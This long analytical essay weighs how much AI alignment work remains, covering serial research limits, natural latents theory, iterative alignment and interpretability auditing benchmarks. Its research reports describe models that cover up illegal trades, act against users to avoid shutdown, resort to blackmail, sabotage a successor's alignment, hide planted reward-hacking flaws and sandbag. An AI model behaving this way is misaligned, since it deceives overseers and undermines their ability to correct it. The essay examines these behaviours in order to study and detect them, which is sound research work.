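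Soares gives a toy example in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be divided among 180 people and completed in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems, each of which takes 25 years from start to finish. Even if work on all four starts today, the full solution will take at least 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is a disaster because it leaves too little time for the four problems, even if it also completes all the work that can be divided.

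The same thing can happen in the example with 85 units left. Suppose 10 of those units must be done in sequence, because each depends on the result of the previous one, and each takes a year. If effort doubles every year, researchers will finish the other 75 units in about three and a half years, but the sequence will take more than six years longer. The work will take ten years in total whether effort grows by 30% or 100% a year, and that total can't be calculated from the growth rate alone.

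Soares draws his evidence from the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that assigning more people to general relativity would have produced it sooner, because somebody had to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, which a later generation has to learn before it can replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even 25 years would be fast. He thinks theory about minds and optimisation is the work that most needs to be done in sequence, while observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

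One objection is that Soares's examples all come from theoretical subjects, whereas engineering can speed up enormously when a country assigns many more people to it, as in wartime. MIRI's side answers that alignment is not yet engineering, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Both points are reasonable, and the dispute still depends on whether alignment is missing a basic idea. The 25-year figure is also invented. Soares's argument shows that a serial part would set a minimum time, but not how long that minimum is.

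Dearnaley doubts that a missing idea is the main obstacle. He expects alignment to resemble air safety or nuclear safety, where people add one precaution after another and fix the flaws they find. He also rejects the assumption that people would need a method too clever for a superintelligence to understand. Hormones such as oxytocin make people care about their families, and people who know exactly how this works mostly still care. That is a fair point about stability, but the example also illustrates the danger. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who love their children and rarely think of donating sperm. Understanding the mechanism did not give them the goal that selection favoured. Dearnaley accepts that his comparison is suggestive and not a tested method.

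AI could shorten serial work as well as parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* shows that, after AI automates research, limits on dividing up the work could slow or prevent an explosion in technology. But it notes that AI researchers might become more intelligent over time as well as more numerous. A better researcher might finish each step in a chain sooner or find a way to skip one. Nobody knows how much this would help with Soares's four problems.

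### Are present methods already enough?

Since late 2025 several researchers have argued that much less work remains than the field used to think. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

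Garriga-Alonso gives his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. The older theory predicted that as companies trained AI harder to score well, it would come to value the wrong things. He observed that companies were doing more and more of this kind of training, and their models were getting better at doing what developers wanted. One objection is that the models don't try to take over because they are still too weak, but he argues that they are also too weak to hide their plans. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and when he was writing, nobody had found one planning to take over the world.

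Garriga-Alonso also reinterprets some of the alarming results. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader came under pressure from its managers, traded illegally on inside information and then covered it up. Adding instructions that strongly discouraged this lowered the rate to nearly 0%, while strongly encouraging it raised the rate to nearly 100%. He thinks the model had simply been guessing what its managers wanted. This reading is plausible, but it would be less reassuring in a company whose managers do want something illegal.

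*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* describes Dalrymple's stronger claim that, more likely than not, some systems are already aligned enough to keep themselves aligned through further reflection and improvement. If he is right, most of the remaining work could get done without people having to find a separate solution for each new level of ability. Even so, Transformer points out that a 5% chance of extinction could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

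Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* reports the best measurements on the hopeful side. In Anthropic's test, one AI tries to get a model to misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Simple changes to training reduced one kind of misbehaviour, in which a model acts against its users to protect itself or its goals, to about zero.

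A model might behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. Leike's team found some training data that made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice, and removed it. The resulting model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less, whereas it should have misbehaved more if noticing tests were the main reason for its good behaviour. Leike concluded that the effect of noticing tests was real but small compared with the progress. He couldn't say whether this held for other companies' models.

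Leike doesn't think these results settle the question. People can still read and understand what the models produce, a situation he calls alignment "on easy mode". His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that have no clear right answer and made little progress. Those tasks matter because people will have to judge more and more such work as AI improves.

Evan Hubinger accepts that current models are mostly well aligned, but he still puts the difficulty of alignment near that of the Apollo program on Olah's scale. He suspects that P versus NP is too pessimistic a comparison, though the true difficulty might be close to it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. The misaligned models they have caught were easy to find and fix because they wrote down their bad intentions in plain words or did absurdly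 villainous things like blackmail. He expects more capable models to hide such behaviour better, and he thinks the blatant villainy so far is a sign that nobody has yet seen what a highly capable misaligned model is like.

His own probabilities show how little the good news had changed his mind. In early 2024 he gave three ways in which training could produce a misaligned AI, each with a chance of being catastrophic:

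| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | What had happened by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned AI | 5–10% | It hadn't happened, and he lowered the figure to 1–5% |
| Later training accidentally picks out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Researchers had seen it, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Companies had done too little of this training to tell |

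The evidence had mostly ruled out the smallest of the three risks. Someone who thought in 2022 that this risk was the main danger would have good reason to become much more optimistic, and might look at the same models as Hubinger and conclude that the work was nearly done.

MIRI's researchers are more pessimistic than Hubinger. According to Transformer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, still fears that there won't be enough time to learn from mistakes before AGI arrives. He also thinks that superintelligence may need up to two more inventions as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If so, some reassuring facts about language models might not apply to superintelligence. MIRI now puts more of its effort into persuading people to pause AI development.

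### Can each model align the next one?

Garriga-Alonso disagreed with Hubinger in the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He compared alignment to building bridges, where engineers learn from each collapse. He argued that people can survive several failures because no single new model will be so far ahead that it can seize power. He also argued that they can use each aligned model to supervise a successor that is only slightly smarter. He thinks Claude 3 Opus is aligned well enough to start this process.

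Hubinger agreed that using each model to help align the next was the main hope, but he worries about sabotage. If people use a misaligned model to design its successor, it could align the successor to itself without needing to seize power, and the method would appear to work until much later. He also expects the gap between one model and the next to keep widening, because AI abilities are growing exponentially. If he is right, each model will be harder to align than the last.

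Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, objected that abilities rise in a straight line on that index, which combines the results of many AI tests. METR's measure, the length of task that an AI can complete, rises exponentially, but its logarithm also rises in a straight line. Hubinger replied that AI companies' revenue was growing exponentially too, and admitted that it was hard to say what any of this meant for supervision.

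The commenter seems right that the shape of these curves can't settle the argument. The answer depends on how often a weaker supervisor catches a stronger model's faults, which researchers can measure directly. Garriga-Alonso cited an experiment in which people without expert knowledge, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger model. But Hubinger reported that Anthropic still relied heavily on people reading the models' work, and Garriga-Alonso conceded that this should lower confidence in his view. He also thought a proper test would probably have to wait for models that are better than humans. That would be late to get the result, because any research needed to repair the method would only start then.

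The two sides may also disagree about what counts as finished work. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, told an interviewer in December that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. By that standard, Dalrymple's 5% leaves nearly all of the work undone. Someone who would accept a 5% risk in exchange for the benefits of superintelligence could consider the work on the same systems finished.

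### What surveys and precedents can add

Surveys offer only indirect evidence. *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment techniques sufficient* (2025) is a Metaculus forecasting question about a future survey. In mid-2025 the median forecast was 30.6%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 15.8% to 51.5%. Only 33 people had taken part, and they answered before most of the arguments above appeared. Still, the median forecaster expected most experts to remain unsatisfied in 2029, which is later than several of the field's own deadlines.

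In February 2026, 59 people at the summit of existential-risk leaders allowed the organisers to publish their answers to a questionnaire. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power by 2100, from any cause, was 25%. They leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more spending, while those who expected it later tended to want less. The attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going, and some may have wanted to move money only because other dangers were getting too little, so the lean towards less doesn't show that they thought alignment was nearly solved.

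Historical precedents are also hard to use. Steam engines took about 200 years to become reasonably safe, rocketry took 69 years to get from its basic equation to the end of Apollo, and P versus NP is still open after 55. These cases may not be typical, because Dearnaley chose them for being on Olah's scale, and problems become famous partly by taking a long time. A researcher who did treat them as typical would expect alignment, which is about 25 years old, to need several more decades. The number of years also reflects how few people were working on a problem. By Dearnaley's count, AI safety has received at least as much effort in 25 years as steam-engine safety did in its first 170.

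The long wait over P versus NP is more worrying, because more effort might not have shortened it. Mathematicians have made progress by proving that three broad approaches can't work, but this gives little indication of when a proof will come. AI could make the history of mathematics a poor guide, since a system that is good at proofs can try far more ideas than people can, and a computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. A theory of alignment might benefit in the same way if researchers could state it as a theorem, but much of alignment doesn't have that form. Leike lists several areas where researchers have found ways to measure progress, including tests for misbehaviour and methods for supervising stronger models. AI should speed those up first. Progress is most likely to continue at its old rate on tasks without clear answers, which is where his team got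 stuck in 2025.

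## What would a solid theoretical result look like by a given year?

John Wentworth has published an account of his alignment research late in every year since 2021, so anyone can compare his progress with the dates he gave. In the first, *The Plan*, he made a gut estimate that the median time to AGI was 10 to 15 years, and he gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. He meant to understand agents well enough first, and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them.

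Wentworth expected a workable paradigm by about the end of 2026. Researchers would then know which questions to ask, which approximations work and how to divide the problem into parts. Engineers who put satellites into orbit already know these things about their own problem and don't have to rethink them before each launch. He based his five-year estimate on a rough judgment of the rate of progress so far and a gut feeling about how close the right concepts were.

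He also set a much nearer goal for the first half of 2022. He hoped to have efficient algorithms, ready to demonstrate, that could extract "natural abstractions" from a simulated world or a trained neural network. Natural abstractions are the concepts that many different minds would form if they learned from the same surroundings.

### Why he would wait until the last two years

Forecasts of AGI hardly affected Wentworth's plan. He wrote that he would change strategy only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away, because he would need that long to build the best alignment method he could from what he understood by then. This included a margin for bad planning and a few rounds of correction, since he expected the work itself to take less than 12 months. Until AGI was that close, he thought, time spent on understanding would be worth far more than time spent on anything else.

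Setting a date for a theoretical result only makes sense if a partial theory is useful. Wentworth thought it would be, since even a partial account of abstraction should improve interpretability and help engineers know which failures to look for. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he compared the work to building a mile-high tower in 1600. Someone in a hurry would do better to test beams and materials than to build taller and taller towers, and would assemble the mile-high one only near the end.

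The rule is hard to follow because nobody knows when the last two years have begun. A researcher who relied on Kokotajlo's forecasts would have continued with theory in January 2026 and found by November that the time to switch had probably passed. Anyone in that position has to work with whatever partial results already exist, so it matters a great deal what Wentworth's partial results are.

### What a gas shows about concepts

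His main result concerns translating concepts between minds. To check what an AI is aiming at, people have to match its internal concepts with their own. They may not be able to, because two models can make identical predictions about the world and still work completely differently inside.

A box of gas is a case where translation ought to be possible. The molecules keep colliding, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their motion. Even a superintelligence would be slightly unsure of their starting positions, so its knowledge of individual molecules would soon be useless for prediction. Wentworth explains in the 2025 update of *The Plan* that only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all have to describe the gas with those quantities. Only somebody who knew the starting state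 exactly, and could compute everything that followed, would do better.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this idea into a definition. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes, without observing the quantity directly. Call it Λ, and let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observable world, such as two well-separated chunks of gas. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

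- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
- *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. The two chunks of gas have the same temperature, and if you know it, you can't learn anything about the molecules in one chunk from the motion of the molecules in the other.

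A natural latent has to meet both conditions to contain everything the parts share and nothing else. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be strings of eight coin flips, where the first four flips of X₂ copy those of X₁ and the last four are independent. The four shared flips are a natural latent. The first flip alone satisfies redundancy, since it appears in both strings, but it fails mediation because the strings also share the next three flips. All eight flips of X₁ satisfy mediation but fail redundancy, because the last four can't be worked out from X₂.

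Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that it can be calculated from his, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short. If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must contain that information too. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

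If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this looks like what an alignment researcher needs, but Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and for many pairs of observables no natural latent exists. The theorem also establishes that a translation exists without showing where in a network to find Bob's latent. In 2023 Wentworth was hoping for a "grand theorem" to fill that gap. It would show that certain structures inside a trained system come to match the natural abstractions in its environment, so that interpretability researchers would know what to look for. Natural latents describe the abstractions in the environment, but the theory of how structures inside the network come to match them is still mostly missing.

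### A small error has to stay small

Real systems meet such conditions only approximately. Two chunks of real gas have nearly the same temperature, so a theorem that held only for exactly equal temperatures would be useless to an engineer. Poor handling of approximation was the biggest problem with Wentworth's mathematics before natural latents. In the newer theory, if Alice's latent meets the conditions to within a small error, anyone who knows Bob's latent has only a small, bounded uncertainty about hers.

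There is a further reason to care about this in alignment. In the first part of the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that approximation is harmless as long as it is robust. Suppose people want an AI to make u as large as possible but can only give it a stand-in, v, which never differs from u by more than ε. The AI picks option a, where v is largest, while people would most have liked option b. Then

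u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

So people lose at most 2ε, however hard the AI searches, but only if the measure is never off by more than ε. In a familiar story, planners judged a Soviet factory by the number of nails it made, so it made useless tacks. They switched to weight and got useless lumps of metal. Either measure might have been a decent guide to an ordinary factory, but each became misleading once somebody tried to maximise it.

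Some existing theory holds up under this kind of pressure. For example, if the radio signal leaking from a device has zero *mutual information* with the signals inside, no attacker can learn anything about them from the leak, because mutual information covers every statistical connection. Zero correlation is a weaker guarantee, since an attacker could still exploit subtler statistical patterns. Wentworth wants concepts that are as dependable as mutual information for alignment.

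Wentworth's own theory took longer to reach that standard than he and Lorell first thought. They use two versions of redundancy. In the strict version, which the theorem above requires, X₁ alone determines Λ. In the looser version, Λ can be partly random, but X₂ adds no information about Λ once X₁ is known. Loose natural latents are fairly easy to look for in data, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a loose one exists, so does a strict one that is nearly as good.

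They offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and in 2025 announced one of their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They expected basically all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. Two outsiders, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, went through the proof line by line and after about 20 hours found that one step was wrong, as they report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. With Lorell's help, they showed that in some cases the error this step introduced had no upper limit. They couldn't repair the proof, but their computer searches suggested that the claim was true, since in the worst case they found, the best strict latent had about 1.82 times the error of the best loose one.

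In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that the strict latent's error is at most 1,771 times the loose one's. He had worked on it with language models for about a month and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Other people soon reduced the factor to 96.

A smaller factor would make the guarantee more useful. If a loose latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 2 would guarantee a strict one with an error of at most 0.002 bits. With a factor of 96, the guarantee is about 0.1 bits, which could still be useful. With 1,771, it is almost 1.8 bits, more than the information in a fair coin flip. The proof also doesn't explain much yet, and Lorell thought it too ugly to write out in prose. Because the programme aims at understanding, he wants a simpler proof as well as a smaller factor.

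Still, AI helped prove in about a month a result that several people had failed to prove over the previous year. Harwood and Gillen had guessed that an automated prover might manage it within a year or two. This supports the idea that AI can speed up even work whose steps must be done in order, at least once the next step has been stated exactly. Most of the remaining steps in Wentworth's plan have not been stated that exactly.

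### Trying the theory on real networks

The demonstration algorithms that Wentworth had hoped for in early 2022 didn't appear. In the 2022 update of *The Plan*, he reported that he and a colleague, Jeffery Andrade, had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He said it basically hadn't worked. A narrower attempt on an image-generating network went quite well, but Wentworth later explained that the network was tiny and that success had meant moving anything in the image in any natural way.

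Wentworth had also spent less time on the project than planned, because he said yes to nearly every conference and trained a lot of new researchers. Theory was moving faster than he had expected and practice a little slower. He pointed out that this can be a warning that a theory is starting to diverge from reality, though he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. He felt on course. He had privately estimated that the whole plan would take about eight years, three for the core concepts and five for getting them to work in practice, which would mean finishing around the end of 2029.

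In late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell began a more serious attempt. They tried to build an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. If the theory was right, the edits should correspond to human concepts, so that a user could, say, move one person's head. They took the easiest and crudest approach at every step. They thought it would probably fail, but expected to learn from the failure.

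After three to four months, the project hadn't worked very well, and they had learned very little. In the 2024 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that both of them now considered it a pretty major mistake. They spent several more weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid flow. The ideal product would be a simulator that automatically determines which summary quantities to track at each scale. The fluid work hadn't produced anything notable either.

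These failures are only weak evidence against the theory, because a crude first attempt can fail even when the theory behind it is correct. This also made the editor a poor milestone, because when it didn't work, Wentworth and Lorell couldn't tell whether the theory or one of their shortcuts was at fault. They would have learned more from a smaller experiment that tested a definite prediction about the network, even if the result had no commercial value.

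### Where the plan stood when the five years were up

By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would settle on a shared paradigm and had lowered his probability of a good outcome to below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth thought this was plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

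| What Wentworth expected | When he said so | When it was due | What he later reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate | 2021 | First half of 2022 | It "basically didn't happen" |
| The field mainly works on decoding the internal language of networks (40% likely) | December 2022 | End of 2023 to end of 2024 | By December 2024 he had largely given up hope of a paradigm for the field |
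| A workable paradigm, even if nobody else adopts it | 2021 | Around the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025 he was still looking for the next major step |
| The whole plan, on his private estimate | 2021, published in December 2022 | Around the end of 2029 | In December 2024 he thought he needed three to four times the productivity |

In the 2025 update he called natural latents a major foothold on the problem, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and said the main task was to find the next. The theory identifies the information that the parts of a system share but offers much less on how to represent it. For example, it might identify pressure and temperature as variables in a gas law, but not the law that connects them. How a trained network comes to represent its surroundings was an even more open question.

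One reader wrote under that update that the progress didn't match how close Wentworth seemed to think he was. The reader thought he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, and so had lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the category of trees. Concepts such as love and humour may also depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI might never form them. Another reader guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had done as much to advance the understanding of concepts, and compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. The first reader strongly disagreed, ranking Wentworth just behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter as a philosopher of alignment.

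How Wentworth ranks among 10,000 people is hard to settle. The complaint about pace is easier to check, and his own dates support it. The objection about love and humour also seems serious, because the theorem only covers concepts that the observable world contains redundantly. It doesn't guarantee anything about a concept that depends on the kind of mind observing the world.

*Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (Duleba, 2026) describes starting full-time technical alignment research on January 1, 2026, and joining Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Despite a strong background in computer science, Duleba had spent more of the year studying than having new ideas, and a few hours of Wentworth's explanations provided about a week's work. A new researcher and a repaired proof are both useful, but they fall far short of the general roadmap and set of tools that Wentworth had expected by about now.

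His rule about the last two years may also apply already. In December 2024 he saw two likely futures. If the new reasoning models were overhyped, AGI was about ten years away and interest in AI would probably collapse within a year or so. If they weren't, AI might be able to improve itself in two to three years, between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. He thought the slower future was more likely. But interest hasn't collapsed, which by his reasoning makes the faster one more likely than it looked then. In that future, the time to change strategy came between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026.

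The 2025 update doesn't describe such a change. Wentworth and Lorell would hand some work to AI if time was short, but they planned to keep working mostly on the foundations until very late, because people would need that understanding to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. They may be right about that need, but it is hard to see what they would build from the theory if they had to start today.

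### Three tests for a result

A *solid* result is one that others can check and that stays useful if the rest of the plan fails. Wentworth's record suggests how to recognise one in theoretical work:

- It survives approximation, with an error small enough to matter in practice.
- It predicts something that people can measure in a real network, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.
- Somebody outside the group has used it for a purpose of their own.

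The translation theorem passes the approximation test. The link between loose and strict latents passes in principle, but its usefulness depends on how much further the factor of 96 can be reduced. Neither result has passed the measurement test. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks form similar internal representations. For example, people can often merge parts of separate networks successfully. This evidence is a good reason to look for a theory of shared concepts, but other researchers found it without using natural latents, so it doesn't confirm Wentworth and Lorell's theory.

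Outside use is harder to judge. Harwood and Gillen's work, part of which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded, shows that others can check the mathematics and find mistakes in it, but they were checking the theory rather than using it for something else. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full-time, and lists related theories by others, such as Sam Eisenstat's "condensation". People outside the group are clearly interested in the question, but they don't necessarily rely on Wentworth's answer.

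A target for the end of 2027 could be quite modest and still pass all three tests. For example, Wentworth and Lorell might publish a prediction that networks of any design, when trained to forecast a simulated gas, will come to represent its energy, particle number and volume, and that researchers will be able to calculate one network's version of these quantities from another's to within a stated error. An unconnected group would then train the networks and test the prediction. This would be far from aligning an AI, but if the prediction failed, everybody would know that something was wrong with the theory, and if it succeeded, interpretability researchers would have a tool to try on other networks.

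The Alignment Research Center, another group that works on theory, wants a better way to estimate how a network behaves. The usual way is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. The Center wants a method that uses the network's internal structure to produce a more accurate estimate with the same amount of computation. Anyone with the network can check whether a proposed method does this.

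Such a method would be most valuable for rare behaviour, where sampling is least efficient. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a million, a million random inputs will turn up one case on average. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 cases, and so 100 million runs. An AI company could use a better estimator even if the rest of the Center's research produced nothing useful. But the method might beat sampling on a small network and not on a large one, so a target with a deadline should specify the network in advance.

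Resolution, a new non-profit, wants results that show companies which alignment methods to use and which to drop. In an interview with Reed (2026), its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, argued that today's experiments can't settle how these methods will behave above human level, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below it in important ways. He expects a sudden change when models pass that level, and he has seen a small version of one. Around 2022 he worked on a Google DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

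Irving's group plans to combine mathematical models with small experiments that reproduce the difficulties of supervising something smarter than its supervisors. A typical result might be that one family of training algorithms works under a particular obstacle while another fails. Irving considers failures valuable too, since proof of a fundamental obstacle could rule out an unsafe way of training or justify slowing down.

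A negative result of this kind also has to hold when its assumptions are only approximately true. If the proof applies only when the obstacle takes an exact mathematical form, a company can fairly reply that its own models don't meet the assumptions. The small experiments would have to show the same failure in networks that meet them only roughly. Outside use would be easy to recognise, because a company would abandon a training method it had planned to scale up.

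Negative results also suit short deadlines. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years of the interview, so between mid-2028 and mid-2029, although he hopes it will take 10 to 20. Wentworth allows 18 to 24 months to turn theory into a working method, so the theory behind a new method would have to be ready between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. A company can stop using a bad method much faster than it can build a good one, so a convincing proof that some method fails could still help in 2028.

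## What would show that interpretability can find most problems in a model?

Wentworth wants a theory that would tell interpretability researchers what to look for inside a network. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Good tools might be enough to reach that goal without such a theory.

Amodei's main reason was that developers don't design a model's behaviour in detail. He compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the water, sunlight and trellis but can't predict the exact shape. So developers can't tell from how they built a model whether it will deceive people. They can question it, but Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which isn't quite useless but is unreliable. He also hoped interpretability would help settle the argument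 over whether AI will seek power. Some people find the theoretical case convincing and others find it laughable, and nobody had yet caught a model thinking power-hungry thoughts in a real situation.

Recent progress had made Amodei hopeful. Researchers had found over 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept, such as hesitation. They had also begun to trace "circuits", the steps by which one feature leads to another. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, and he expected there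 to be millions.

Amodei's forecast of 2030 to 2035 was about very advanced AI, so the 2027 goal doesn't strictly contradict it. But if powerful AI arrived as early as he feared, Anthropic would have to check very advanced models in 2027, and the goal would be three to eight years ahead of his forecast.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow spells out what such a gap would mean for governments, which would have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind. (The memo attributes Amodei's forecast to AI companies in general, but its only source is his essay.)

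### What the goal leaves undefined

Anthropic could claim success under some readings of the goal and would clearly fail under others.

| Wording | An easy reading | A hard reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Interpretability can" | The tools help auditors who also use other tests | The tools find problems that other tests miss |
| "reliably" | A skilled team succeeds if it has enough time | A routine audit works on every new model, with few false alarms |
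| "most" | More than half of the flaws that somebody planted | At least 90% of all flaws, including ones nobody suspected |
| "model problems" | Odd habits, such as flattery | Deception that the model actively conceals |
| "by 2027" | By December 31, 2027 | By January 1, 2027 |

Amodei's long-run hope is for a "brain scan" that would probably identify problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safety training. This suggests that finding odd habits would not be enough.

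The share of problems a tool finds can be misleading, because problems differ in severity. If a model has 19 harmless quirks and one tendency to sabotage safety research, a tool that finds only the quirks has found 95% of the problems but missed the only dangerous one. A useful score would therefore report severe problems separately.

The definition of "reliably" should also limit false alarms. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and an audit catches 90% of the flawed models but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 45 flawed models and 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. A clean result would still be informative, because only 5 of the 860 models that pass are flawed. But a company that has seen many false alarms, and loses money with every week of delay, may start to ignore them.

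### Hiding a flaw and looking for it

Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so nobody can calculate what share of them a tool finds. Researchers work around this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, the flaw concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The first team taught a model that reward models had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to exploit those biases and keep this secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams looking for the flaw found it. Amodei adds that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

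That was encouraging, but all four teams were looking for the same flaw. The game showed that people could find this one, but it provided very little evidence about what share of other flaws they would find. The sample was also tiny. Even if the four attempts were independent, three successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 25%.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 flawed versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, for example, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model and made ten guesses about its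 behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool, which raised this to 58%, has a second AI write many varied texts for the flawed model to continue, and the auditor reads the results. None of the three best tools looked inside the models, and no tool that did reached 52%.

The interpretability tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

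Some of these failures were the auditor's fault. One of the flawed models cheated on coding tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into features, pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, which was a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable AI might have followed the hint, so scores on this test could rise quickly without any advance in interpretability.

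Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the test doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), a team tried to determine which of five models were hiding their abilities and which were harmless. The team classified only one correctly at first, and two after trying more methods.

### How many flaws would be enough

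If a tool finds each flaw with probability p, it finds n independent flaws in a row with probability pⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at least 90%, a researcher needs a test so long that a tool with p = 0.9 would get a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9 ≈ 28.4.

The test therefore needs 29 flaws, and the auditors have to find all of them. If they miss one, they need a longer test to support the same claim.

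| Claim, at 95% confidence | Flaws needed if auditors find them all | Flaws needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finds at least half | 5 | 8 |
| It finds at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| It finds at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

So testing "most" in its weakest sense takes only a few different flaws, whereas a claim of 99% would require hundreds. Repeating the search for the same flaw doesn't help much. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which shows how consistently it finds each flaw, but their benchmark has only 14 different behaviours. If an auditor found all 14 every time, and they were a random sample of possible flaws, the result would support a claim that it finds at least about 81% of flaws.

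The planted flaws are not a random sample, which is a more serious problem than their number. Researchers plant the flaws they can think of, and they do it with brief training on one subject, which tends to change a small part of the network in ways that are easy to read. A flaw that develops by accident over months of training on many tasks may be more spread out and harder to find. But planted flaws could also be harder to find than some real ones, because the researchers deliberately trained these models not to reveal them.

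AuditBench shows that an auditor's success can depend heavily on how the flaws were planted. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor's success rate was 51.3% on models trained one way and 22.2% on models trained another way, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If the training method alone can more than halve the success rate, it is hard to predict the rate for flaws that nobody planted.

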